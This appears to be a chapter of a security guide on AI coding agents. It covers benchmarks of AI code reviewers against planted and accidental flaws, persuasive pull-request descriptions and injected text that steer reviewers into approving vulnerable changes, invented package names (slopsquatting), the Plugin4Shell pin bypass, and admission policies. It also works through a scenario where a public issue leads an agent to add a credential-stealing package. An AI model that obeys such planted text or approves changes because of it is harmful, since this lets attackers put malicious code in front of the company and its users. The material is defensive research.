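*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built SecPRBench, a collection of 265 real changes that had accidentally introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. It gave eight models each change, its commit message and the repository, and counted a success only if the model explained the actual flaw. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) ran a similar evaluation at Airbnb on 40 pull requests that had introduced flaws the company later confirmed. *PRWeaver* and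 *CyberDual* used deliberate attacks, and the researchers ran each one to prove it worked.

| Experiment | What the reviewers examined | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri | 40 accidental flaws in Airbnb's own code | 18%, 32% and 52% for three models |
| SecPRBench | 265 accidental flaws in C, C++ and Rust projects | 32.5% to 78.1% for eight models |
| PRWeaver | 208 planted attacks, each in a single pull request | 42% to 79% for six combinations of tool and model |
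| CyberDual | 1,088 planted memory errors in C and C++ libraries | 85% to 91% for three reviewers |

The table can't be used to rank the models because the test conditions differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% of the flaws at Airbnb and, in a different tool, 79% of the *PRWeaver* attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 found 59% in SecPRBench and 85% in *CyberDual*. The reviewers in *CyberDual* had an easier task because their instructions named the type of flaw. At Airbnb, many of the flaws were missing permission checks in the company's private frameworks, and the models had instructions not to report anything doubtful. The payments company's loosened rule resembles Airbnb's flaws more than a memory error, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to the chance of catching it.

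Newer models find more flaws. In SecPRBench, GPT-6 sol found 58 that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

Small changes caused a surprising number of failures at Airbnb. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. These pull requests changed one-line parameters, added feature switches or build dependencies, or edited configuration, all places where it is easy to introduce a permission flaw. When the researchers instead asked the same model to audit code that already contained a known flaw, it found 37% of the flaws, up from 18% when it reviewed pull requests. The two sets of flaws differed somewhat, but the model could evidently have caught more in the pull requests than it did.

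Too much material can also make attacks harder to detect. *PRWeaver* mixed each attack with 24 genuine pull requests. Three reviewing tools detected 50% to 60% of the attacks when they examined the pull requests one at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they received the whole batch at once. In *CyberDual*, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 80% of 143 attacks when it saw the full run of project history around them, and 90% when it saw only the edited commits and those that depended on them.

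Datadog, a monitoring company whose security team checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week with a language model, had the same problem. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues explain that the model's judgment got worse on large changes, so their system splits them into pieces and gives the whole change the worst verdict of any piece. This keeps one bad line from being missed among thousands, but it can't help with an attack whose two halves are harmless separately and land in different pieces. In one *CyberDual* attack, the attacker removed two safeguards in commits far apart, and the reviewer opened both and approved them as an optimisation. Giving the reviewer one change at a time, while letting it look up anything else in the repository, seems the best compromise in these results. Being able to look things up helps, since hiding the project's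 history from the *PRWeaver* reviewers lowered detection by 4 to 11 percentage points.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

An AI reviewer may reject a malicious change for an unrelated reason. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer, on 31 malicious changes. It blocked 24 but identified the real flaw in only 16. It did worst when the flaw was something missing, such as an ownership check. It blocked nine of 14 such changes and identified the flaw in three. It identified none of the seven flaws for which the evidence lay outside the changed files.

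SecPRBench shows the same weakness in a different way. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw.

If a reviewer objects to the wrong code, the developer can fix the problem it named and win its approval with the attack still in place. *CyberDual* let reviewers make the repairs themselves, and in 79 of the 100 attacks that survived GPT-6-Sol's review, the model had edited the wrong code. A team that sent rejected changes back to a person, instead of merging the repaired version, would have had another chance to stop some of these attacks. A reviewer's objection to a change in a sensitive place is a reason to re-examine the whole change, not just the line it flagged.

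### How many alarms are real

Three of the four experiments in the table provide little or no information about false alarms. SecPRBench gives some indication of how common they are, because it also tested the models on repaired versions of the same changes. The models reported at least one problem in 60% to 97% of the repaired versions. Some of those reports may be correct, since repaired code can contain other flaws, but a company that blocked every change with a reported problem would block most of its changes.

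Rare events make this worse. Suppose that 1 change in 10,000 is malicious, and that a check catches 80% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. These inputs are invented, since nobody knows the true rate for an ordinary company. Of a million changes:

- 100 are malicious, and the check flags 80 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the check flags 2% of them, which is 19,998.

The share of flags that are real is

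`80 / (80 + 19,998) = 0.4%`

or about one in 250. At 2,000 changes a week, the company's engineers would investigate 40 false alarms a week and meet a real attack roughly every six weeks. By then they would have learned to close the alarms unread. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* describes this happening with tools that scan Python packages. With false-alarm rates of 15% to 30%, analysts face more than 4,000 false alerts a week, and some organisations switch the tools off or loosen their settings.

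If the check caught every malicious change, the share of flagged changes that are malicious would rise to only 0.5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.03% instead would raise it to 21%.

Datadog reports a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, down from over 10% in its first version. Lamb and colleagues spent about six months reducing it, mostly collecting examples, describing known false alarms to the model and excluding safe patterns. At 10,000 pull requests a week, that rate means three false alarms a week. Reducing false alarms may have caused the system to miss some attacks. The team reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on malicious and on harmless changes) of just over 93.5%. If both figures come from the same tests, the system caught at least 87% of the malicious changes. It examines changes after they merge, so it raises an alarm but doesn't block anything. Datadog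 says it has since detected penetration tests, bug-bounty work and a real attack campaign. The company sells the tool, and the test set contained only hundreds of changes.

Outside a company's own repository, a larger share of a detector's flags can be correct. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) ran a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, with its false-alarm rate set to 0.1%. It averaged 2.48 malicious packages and two false alarms a day, so more than half of its flags were correct. This was partly because of the low false-alarm rate and partly because about one package in 1,000 turned out to be malicious, ten times the rate in the example above. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages, and 113 of those were malicious. *MalTotal* (2026) flagged 1,553 of 120,000 repositories. Manual review removed 502 of these as false alarms, often because they were administration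 tools that legitimately do things malware does secretly.

However, obvious malware is easier to recognise than a weakened rule, so a company shouldn't expect figures like these when it looks for changes such as the one to its payment check.

### A reviewer that reads the same text

An outsider who influenced the agent can also influence the model that reviews the agent's change. Suppose the agent copied the web page's reasoning into a code comment and the pull request description. The reviewing model reads that text along with the code, just as the agent read the page. The text might contain a direct instruction to approve, but more often it only needs to make the change sound reasonable.

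Melo and colleagues reversed real security fixes and showed eight AI reviewers the same vulnerable changes under different descriptions. The descriptions that were most effective at getting changes past review referred to a previous approval or to compatibility with other software. Under these, the weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35% of the changes. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 did much better, but the descriptions still affected them. Of the changes GLM-5 missed when the description claimed prior approval, it rejected over 80% when the description was different. The researchers had discarded the changes that two small models both rejected, so these rates apply to the harder cases.

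*PRWeaver* found a similar effect. Detection fell by 10 to 18 points when an attack shared a pull request with genuine work and the description accounted for both. In one case, the reviewer accurately described two edits that weakened a "trust this browser" feature, then treated them as a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience, as a human colleague might well have done.

The remedy with the best evidence is to hide the author's explanation of a change from the AI reviewer. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vulnerable changes that AI reviewers had approved because of persuasive text. Once the researchers removed the description, and where necessary the commit message and comments, the reviewers rejected 28 of the 32 changes, about the same proportion as before anyone added the text.

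An honest description explains why a change exists, so if the description is withheld, the original request can provide that explanation instead. For the payments change, the reviewing model would receive the changed lines and the developer's sentence about retries, but nothing that the agent read or wrote about its work. It could still open other files, but should take its instructions from the version of AGENTS.md already on the main branch, because the proposed version may be part of the attack. After giving a verdict, the model can read the description and report whether it changes that verdict. A person can then look closely at the cases where it did.

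Some of the author's text always remains, because names and messages are part of the code. Chen and colleagues designed their reviewer, PRGuard, to treat everything the author controls as untrusted, but they still list prompt injection among its weaknesses. The reviewing job therefore shouldn't have access to any valuable credentials.

Reviewing code in a fresh session helps even if the same model wrote it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of their own code, each with a flaw that a theorem prover had confirmed, and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable. But those flaws were accidental. If somebody had poisoned a model's training so that it wrote a particular flaw, the model might also have learned to overlook that flaw.

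### When two checks miss the same thing

Using a second model from another company avoids that particular danger, and it is tempting to multiply the benefits. Suppose that each of two checks misses 20% of malicious changes, again an invented figure. The share that both miss is

`P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)`

If the checks are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, and the result is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The answer changes quickly if hard cases are hard for both:

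| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Share that both miss |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 20%, so the second check adds nothing |

In practice, reviewers' misses are not independent. The three reviewers in *CyberDual* let through 14.3%, 10.9% and 9.2% of the 1,088 attacks. If their misses had been independent, fewer than two attacks should have survived all three, but 28 did. In SecPRBench, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws, compared with fewer than one expected if their misses were independent. The researchers note that some of those 23 may reflect strict marking or a shared error by the grading model.

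A second company's model is still worth having. In *CyberDual*, it caught about two thirds of what a Claude reviewer had missed. At that rate, the 20% missed in the table would fall to about 7%, though the second model's 91% catch rate on its own would suggest about 2%. Adding more models helps less and less. In SecPRBench, the best four together found 241 of the 265 flaws, and the other four added one.

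The overlap may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Neither paper measured code review, but the pattern fits the results of *CyberDual* and SecPRBench.

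A different kind of check is less likely to miss the same problems as the reviewing models. The result of a test that tries to pay an unapproved account doesn't depend on how anyone reads the code or describes the change. For the same money, the payments company would probably gain more from writing that test than from adding a third reviewing model.

### Where to spend attention

No company can give every change the attention it would need, so it has to decide which changes get more. The useful question is how much harm a small edit in that place could do, whoever wrote it. Stricter review makes sense for changes to:

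- build and release files, including the conditions that start a workflow
- dependencies, including the files that record their exact versions
- permissions, credentials, login code and network access
- assistant instructions and settings, such as AGENTS.md, skills and editor configuration
- tests and scanner rules, when the change removes, weakens or silences them
- the organisation's own critical rules, such as where payments may go

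Lamb and colleagues name dependency updates, workflow configuration and permission changes among the places where attackers hide. The Airbnb results are a reason never to exempt such changes from inspection just because they are short. A file's type should not exempt it either, since the waiver for files ending in .md would have exempted AGENTS.md.

Sorting changes this way also raises the share of flags that are real. Suppose that 5% of changes touch these files and that they include half of all the malicious ones. Of the million changes, 50,000 are then sensitive and 50 of those are malicious. The same check flags 40 of the 50 and about 1,000 harmless changes, so nearly 4% of its flags are real instead of 0.4%. That is still a poor ratio, but a team can keep taking the flags seriously.

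For the sensitive group, stricter review could mean approval by the file's owner and a second person, both told explicitly to look for security problems. An AI reviewer would examine the change without seeing its description, and would have to open the code that depends on the edited lines before giving a verdict. The payments change would have been in this group automatically because of one file it edited. The list of sensitive files should itself count as a sensitive file, and the check should read it from the main branch, so that no change can exempt itself from stricter review.

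Three further rules add little work. A change that mixes sensitive and ordinary edits should go back to its author to be split, which agents can do in minutes. A sensitive edit that the request doesn't explain should wait until the requester explains it. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the remaining changes closely, because those contain half of the attacks in the example, and an attacker who learns which edits are listed as sensitive will avoid them.

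A company can also measure its own reviewers instead of relying on published rates. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri built their test from bug reports, penetration tests and fixes, which many companies already keep. They traced each flaw to the pull request that introduced it and showed that pull request to the reviewer without saying anything was wrong. The payments company could do the same with its own past mistakes and add harmless changes to count false alarms.

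## Verifying the packages and plugins that an assistant installs

Reviewing a change before it merges is too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Suppose the payments company's agent installs a helper package for the retry code. It picks a name, and perhaps a version, and runs an install command. The package manager looks up the name in a registry, downloads the package and everything it depends on, and may run the packages' installation scripts with the developer's permissions. A script may have copied the developer's credentials before a reviewer sees the new dependency.

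Python packages distributed as source and Rust packages with build scripts can run their own code while they are being built. Prebuilt Python packages run nothing during installation, but their code runs as soon as the agent imports them to test them.

People who type install commands themselves sometimes notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar registry before pressing Enter. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) points out that an agent with automatic approval removes this check.

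### Do agents look at the evidence?

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents use the evidence that projects publish about their releases. Shan drew six research projects from a list of 87, three for supercomputing and three for quantum computing, and prepared nine versions of each:

- the unmodified project
- one with a software bill of materials
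- two with a signed release, one signed by the declared identity and one by somebody else
- two with a build attestation, again with the right and the wrong signer
- one with a security file listing the project's official channels
- one with all four kinds of evidence, all valid
- one whose own metadata files contradicted each other

Shan asked three models to install these projects, using one harness that requested approval before each command and one that didn't. Shan registered the plan in advance and scored 1,920 trials from logs of the files the agents opened and the commands they ran, ignoring what the agents said they had done.

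In nine trials (0.5%), the agent opened a piece of evidence before deciding whether to install. No agent ran a command to verify any evidence, so the experiment can't show whether agents would recognise a forged signature.

Shan also ran a smaller supplement with three more capable models, using only the unmodified projects and those with all four kinds of evidence.

| Model | Trials | Opened evidence before deciding | Cost per trial |
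|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | 1,200 | 0 | No charge |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | $0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | 72 | 0 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | $1.00 |

The overall rate of 0.5% depends heavily on the mix of models. Most of the trials used a small local model that finished in about two steps and never explored the project. Claude Sonnet 5 opened evidence in 2.5% of its trials, which works out to $4.11 per trial in which it did so. Claude Fable 5 cost ten times as much per trial and never opened any, but it completed only 50 of 72 planned trials before the study reached its $100 spending limit, so its true rate could be as high as 7%. Still, these results give no evidence that a company can get verification by paying for a better model.

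Asking for approval didn't help either. Agents opened evidence in three of 960 trials with the approval step and six of 960 without it. But a script granted every request, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a person sometimes refused.

Shan's agents installed research software from a local copy, without network access, and most of their install commands failed because dependencies were unavailable. An agent that already has the project's files may also be less likely to check where they came from than one that downloads an unfamiliar package by name. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about ordinary installations from npm or PyPI, but they do show that publishing signatures and attestations accomplishes little if the program installing the package never reads them.

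### Misspelled names and untrusted sources

Bagmar and Saraf tested agents in conditions closer to an ordinary installation. They edited the setup files of Python projects so that following them would install the wrong package, a package from the wrong source, or a vulnerable version. They then asked nine combinations of seven models and four harnesses to set up the projects, without mentioning security. The table shows the combined results for seven of their attacks. An index is a server where the package manager looks up names.

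| What the agent encountered | Runs in which it noticed before installing |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling, such as "tranformers" | 268 of 270 |
| A plausible variant, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core" | 217 of 270 |
| An extra index at a local address | 17 of 90 |
| An extra index on an outside website | 30 of 90 |
| An extra index listed inside the requirements file | 25 of 90 |
| A version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
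| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

The agents were good at recognising wrong package names but poor at questioning package sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that this comes from training, because security advisories often discuss misspelled packages, while companies with private code routinely add an extra package index.

The harness affected the results as much as the model did. Claude Opus 4.8 detected the local index in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the outside website in none of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in all 10 in Copilot. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to security guidance in Copilot's instructions. A company that tests a model in one harness may therefore get different results in another.

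Some agents gave a correct warning, but only after installing the package. In Claude Code, Opus named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs, always after installation. A late warning still helps with a vulnerable version, which is usually harmless until the program uses the faulty code, but it can't stop a malicious installation script that has already run.

Extra instructions helped only with the danger they described. When Bagmar and Saraf told OpenAI's models to examine package sources, the models detected the index in the requirements file 93% of the time, up from 0%, but still installed every vulnerable version. A separate instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's score on one vulnerable package from 2 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that agents are worse at this than developers.

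### Package names that models invent

A model may recommend a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers that name, anyone who then follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. This attack is known as "slopsquatting".

The standard measurement comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the commercial models' package references were invented, compared with 21.7% for the open-source models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates, including the one open-weight model's, ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The best commercial models had hardly improved since 2024.

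An attacker needs package names that models invent repeatedly. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* quotes a finding that 58% of invented names appeared more than once in ten runs. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models produced, so an attacker who registered just one of them could reach customers of several vendors.

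These rates describe models answering from memory. An agent that searches the registry first can discover that a package is missing, but once somebody registers the name, the search succeeds and appears to confirm the mistake. In a small test by Bagmar and Saraf, all seven models correctly identified which package a project needed from its code, so invented names may be less common when an agent can read an existing project.

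Evidence of real attacks is limited. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names after about six months and found that people had registered 25, at least one of them with malware. Some of the other registrants may have been researchers or defenders. A list of some of the names accidentally became public during those months. The listed names attracted no more registrations than the rest, but the comparison could have detected only a large difference. At least 23 names that the models still suggested had previously hosted malware.

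In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido found AI tools recommending react-codeshift, an unregistered npm package name that blends two real ones. According to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*, he registered it before an attacker could, and the name spread to 237 repositories through copied agent skills. Aikido also describes a malicious package, unused-imports, which still had 233 downloads a week in early February. The genuine package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. The shortened name looks like an error a model would make, but people could make it too, and Aikido can't prove that the attacker chose the name because models recommend it.

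### Plugin4Shell

Agents also install plugins, which bundle skills with tool settings and can change how the agents behave in every later session. Red Hat (2026) warns that plugins inherit all the user's permissions, and that reinstalling an unpinned plugin fetches whatever is on its repository's default branch at that moment.

Some marketplaces therefore pin each plugin to a reviewed commit. The security company AIR had earlier reported that outsiders could gain control of 925 skills in use by taking over the repositories behind them.

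On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce those pins. The agents asked git for the pinned commit but didn't check which commit they received. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that git allows a branch name to look exactly like a commit hash, and may choose the branch when both exist. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use this to substitute other code, while the agent reported that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a related fault in a later step. If the plugin was already installed, the victim didn't have to click anything.

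An agent can use a commit hash to request code and to check that the code it receives matches. The affected agents used the hash only to request code. The fix is one line that looks up the hash of the commit on disk and stops if it differs from the pin. Without that check, the pin records which version the marketplace specified, but not which one the agent installed.

Anthropic fixed the fault in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, but it advises updating the agent, because a marketplace can't fully compensate for a comparison that the agent skips. A company can also copy reviewed plugins into a repository it controls and let its agents install only from there, so that the original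 owner can't swap the code.

Even a properly enforced pin covers only the plugin's own files. If a plugin starts a tool that downloads its latest packages each time it runs, the downloaded code can change without any change to the plugin.

### Controls that don't depend on the agent's judgment

Bagmar and Saraf built a program of about 400 lines that intercepts install commands in Claude Code and checks names, sources and versions before anything runs. It stopped 10 of 11 attacks. It missed the misleading error message because the recommended package was real and looked ordinary, although every model had recognised this attack. The name and source checks also wrongly flagged five of PyPI's 1,000 most popular packages. The 10 of 11 result is probably optimistic because they had designed the program around these same attacks. The program also doesn't cover commands that install from a project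 file without naming any package. Tencent (2026) offers a similar hook for packages that assistants choose unprompted, and *SkillGate* screens skills before an agent installs them.

Package managers and networks can enforce several simpler rules for every program, including agents.

**Lockfiles.** A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. The command `npm ci` installs only those versions and stops if a file's hash differs, and pip, Python's standard installer, can do the same with `--require-hashes`. Plugin4Shell lacked this comparison. But if a bad package was recorded in the lockfile to begin with, these commands will keep installing it. The payments company could let its agents install freely from the existing lockfile and require approval before they add anything to it.

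Companies can run a filtering proxy, a server between their machines and the public registries that refuses packages that break their rules. If the firewall also blocks every other package source, the agent can't install from an extra index on an outside website, whether or not it notices that index. The proxy should reserve the names of the company's internal packages. Otherwise, a package manager that searches both the internal and public registries may install a stranger's public package that has the same name and a higher version number.

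Waiting one day before installing new releases would have avoided both the malicious TanStack packages and Cline's unauthorised release, because other people discovered them within hours. It would not have stopped the xz back door, which stayed hidden for weeks, and it does not protect against a malicious package that has been on the registry for a year. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the rule needs to allow exceptions.

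Most packages work without running code at installation, so a project can block installation scripts by default and approve the few it needs. This removes the easiest way for a package to attack the machine before review, but malicious code elsewhere in the package can still run when the agent starts the tests.

### npm's new defaults

npm adopted the last of these rules in version 12, which it released on 8 July 2026, as Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports. pnpm, another package manager for the same registry, had done so 18 months earlier.

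Three things that `npm install` used to do automatically now need explicit permission, according to GitHub (2026):

- running a dependency's installation scripts
- fetching dependencies directly from git repositories
- fetching dependencies from other web addresses

The git rule closes a less obvious security hole, where a dependency's settings file could replace the git program and run code even with scripts switched off.

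A developer lists the blocked scripts, approves the trusted ones, and commits the approvals in `package.json`. With these defaults, the package in Khan's attack on Cline could not have run its installation script unless the agent had also approved the script. An agent that can edit `package.json` can add such an approval, so the company should treat changes to the approvals as sensitive. An approval can still take effect on the agent's machine before anyone reviews it, which is a reason to keep valuable credentials off that machine.

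npm left the waiting period optional. It has offered one since February 2026, but the setting is off by default, whereas pnpm has refused releases less than 24 hours old since April, according to Stephane Robert's blog. Version 12 of npm adds a setting for exempting particular packages, npm's list of changes shows. Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing an update, according to Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. That doesn't restrict an agent that installs the new version itself.

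### Provenance at installation

With scripts blocked, a company can download packages and check them before any of their code runs. The `npm audit signatures` command verifies the registry's signatures and any provenance for the packages in a project. It has no record of which repository each package should come from, so the company has to specify that itself.

When an agent has just chosen a package, there may be no expected origin to compare its provenance against, and an attacker who registers an invented name can also obtain valid provenance. The check is more useful for updates, because earlier versions show what to expect. pnpm has an optional setting that refuses a new version if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier versions. If a project normally publishes through its build workflow, this setting would block a release that an attacker uploaded with a stolen password.

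When someone uploads a file, PyPI checks its attestations and rejects any it can't verify, a rule it adopted after finding that many of the older PGP signatures on the site were unverifiable (PyPI, 2024). Users can also verify attestations themselves, as PyPI's documentation explains.

In November 2026 PyPI added a security tab for this information to its project pages. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that, in the interviews behind the design, users couldn't tell from a status label alone what an attestation demonstrated, and most cared more about whether a package was useful than whether it was secure. A redesign announced in July also separates facts that PyPI has recorded or verified from those that a maintainer supplied (PyPI, 2026). These changes should help a person deciding whether to approve a new dependency, but they don't help an agent that installs from the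 command line and never opens the page.

Many packages still have no attestation. Current figures for whole registries are hard to find, and the available counts cover small groups. Among 30 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects that Shan checked by hand, two published signed releases, one had an attestation and none had a bill of materials. Research software may well lag behind popular web packages, so this is weak evidence about npm or PyPI overall. But a company that refused every package without provenance would probably have to replace or rebuild many of its dependencies. It would be easier to start by requiring provenance from packages that already have it and sending new packages without it to a person for approval.

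## Deciding whether to admit code: combining the evidence

When an agent's change is ready to merge, the payments company may have a commit signature, test results, approvals, a session record and some facts about any new package. An admission policy determines whether that evidence is enough to admit the change. It specifies which attestations the company requires, whose signatures count, how many people must agree, what is exempt, who can override the rules in an emergency, and what happens when evidence is missing.

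The repository's host applies the policy to a proposed change at merge, and the machines that run the software apply it to a finished artifact at deployment. Those machines can't directly check who reviewed the code or what the agent read, so they rely on source provenance or a verification summary as evidence that the merge rules were in force.

### How Google checks jobs before they run

Google runs most of its services on Borg, an internal system that assigns jobs to machines. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the check that each job must pass, as it stood in May 2024. Every service has its own policy, and changing a policy is itself a code change that needs review. By default, the policy has three requirements:

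- Google can trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code came from a specified place in the main repository, which generally means that an engineer other than the author reviewed it.
- The job's configuration went through the same review as the code.

When somebody submits a job, Borg's central controller uses the checking system to determine whether the job meets the policy. If it does, the controller issues the certificate the job needs to prove its identity to other services. A job that fails the check doesn't start and gets no credentials, even if the person who submitted it had permission to deploy.

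Google built this system to guard against insiders acting alone, including honest employees whose accounts an attacker has taken over. A manipulated agent is a similar threat because it can also do harm through an account with legitimate access. Google's description doesn't cover changes written by an agent, so it's unclear whether the engineer who requested such a change may be its only reviewer. Google also acknowledges that it often can't apply the same review to every outside change to the open-source code it imports.

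Some services, usually those that can't reach sensitive data, have looser policies, and a few have the check switched off. In an emergency, an engineer can deploy unreviewed code by setting a flag and giving a reason. The system records the reason and a snapshot of the code, then alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. It also checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that no longer meet their policy.

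### A Kubernetes admission controller

Companies without Borg often use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs packaged as container images. Before Kubernetes starts an image, it can send the request to an admission controller, which accepts or rejects it. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes an admission controller that checks signatures and attestations.

An administrator writes policies that each apply to certain images and list trusted signers, which may be keys or workflow identities. An image must satisfy every policy that applies to it, but a valid signature from any one listed signer satisfies a policy. If the company wants two signatures out of three, it must add a rule that counts them. The controller also replaces an image's tag, a name that can later point to a different image, with the image's hash, so the image that runs is the one it checked.

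Requiring several signers protects against the compromise of one. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) gives the example of a policy that requires a central build, a vulnerability scan and approval from testers. An attacker who controls the scanner still has to get past the central build and the testers.

The two systems treat missing evidence differently:

| Situation | Google's Borg check | Sigstore's controller |
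|---|---|---|
| A required attestation is missing or invalid | Blocks the job | Rejects the image, or only warns if the policy is in warning mode |
| No policy applies to the image | Shouldn't arise, because every service must have a policy | Rejects the image by default |
| The service or area is outside enforcement | Allows the job under a looser policy | Admits the image unchecked |

The last row is easy to overlook. Kubernetes divides a cluster into areas called namespaces, and Sigstore's controller by default checks only those that an administrator has labelled. A company could therefore install the controller and write a strict policy, but the policy would not be enforced if no namespace were labelled. GitHub's *Enforce artifact attestations* includes a warning about this.

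GitHub's ready-made policy for Sigstore's controller rejects images from outside the payments company's own GitHub organisation, but an agent that can run workflows in any of the company's repositories could still produce an image that passes. The company should therefore name the particular release workflow it trusts. It should also specify what the attestation must contain, because otherwise the controller checks only that a trusted signer issued one.

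Emergency overrides need similar care. People trigger the one in Google's commercial Kubernetes service by adding a label to the job's configuration. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains how to find the resulting entry in the audit log. An agent that can edit and deploy that configuration could also add the label, and anyone checking the log would find out only after the code was running.

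### A policy for the payments company

The policy below combines checks from the earlier sections. "Sensitive" files are files in which a small edit can do great harm, including those that list dependencies.

```
TO MERGE change C into main:
  read these rules and lists from main, never from C

  approvers = authorised people, other than the uploader,
              who approved C's final revision after a fresh login
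  needed = 1
  if C edits a sensitive file:
      needed = 2
  if C has no session record, or the record shows text
     that any outsider could have written:
      needed = needed + 1
  if there are fewer approvers than needed:      REFUSE
  if any required test fails:                    REFUSE

  for each package P that C adds or updates,
  including indirect dependencies:
      if P's version and hash are not recorded:  REFUSE
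      if P is on a list of known malware:        REFUSE
      if this version is under 3 days old:       REFUSE
      if earlier versions had provenance
         and this one does not:                  REFUSE
      if P is new to the company and the
         dependency owner has not approved it:   REFUSE

  ACCEPT, and have the host sign source provenance

TO DEPLOY artifact A as service S:
  if A has no valid build provenance:            REFUSE
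  if its signer and builder are not a pair
     trusted at build level 3:                   REFUSE
  if its repository, branch, workflow or other
     parameters differ from those set for S:     REFUSE
  if its commit has no source provenance showing
     that the merge rules were in force:         REFUSE
  if A, its commit or any of its packages is on
     the blocked list:                           REFUSE
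  ACCEPT

TO OVERRIDE a refusal to deploy:
  require two people, each with a fresh login and a reason
  alert the security team and the owners of S
  expire after 24 hours
```

The company refuses any change that lacks build provenance, because its own platform always produces it. A change that lacks a session record only needs an extra reviewer. Refusing those changes would stop anyone from writing code by hand, while ignoring the missing record would let a manipulated agent avoid scrutiny by switching off the recorder. Some of the extra reviews fall on developers who never used an agent, because the policy provides no way to distinguish their commits from an agent's.

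The exposure rule covers only text that any outsider could have written, such as a public issue, so that most changes don't need the extra reviewer.

Each exception to the waiting period should name one package version, have an owner and expire, because a permanent exception created during one incident can let in something unrelated a year later.

### A harmful package in a date fix

Suppose a customer opens a public issue because the client library displays some February dates incorrectly. An attacker replies with a technical explanation and instructions to use a small date package, which the attacker published 40 days earlier. The package fixes the dates but also copies credentials from any production machine it runs on.

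A developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent reads the issue, adds the package and commits the change with the developer's key. A colleague then approves the change. The table shows what each check reports.

| Check | What it reports | Is it true? | Is the change stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit signature | The developer's key signed the commit | Yes | No |
| Tests | Every required test passed | Yes | No |
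| Recorded hash | The package is the version listed | Yes | No |
| Package age | The version is 40 days old | Yes | No |
| Malware list | There is no match | Yes, because nobody has reported it | No |
| Package provenance | The package came from its stated repository | Yes, and the attacker owns that repository | No |
| New package | The company has never used it | Yes | Held until the dependency owner approves |
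| Session record | The agent read a public issue | Yes | Raises the approvals needed from two to three |
| Review | One person has approved | Yes | Held until two more people approve |
| Source provenance, if it merges | The merge rules were in force | Yes | No |
| Build provenance, if it merges | BuildCo built the release from the merged commit | Yes | No |

None of the checks identifies the package as malicious. Two rules hold the change because of where it came from and what it touches, and the reviewers those rules bring in must decide whether to admit it. The most useful question for them is why a date fix needs a new package. If they rely on the issue for the answer, they will be reading the attacker's explanation. If they all approve, nothing later in the policy will stop the release.

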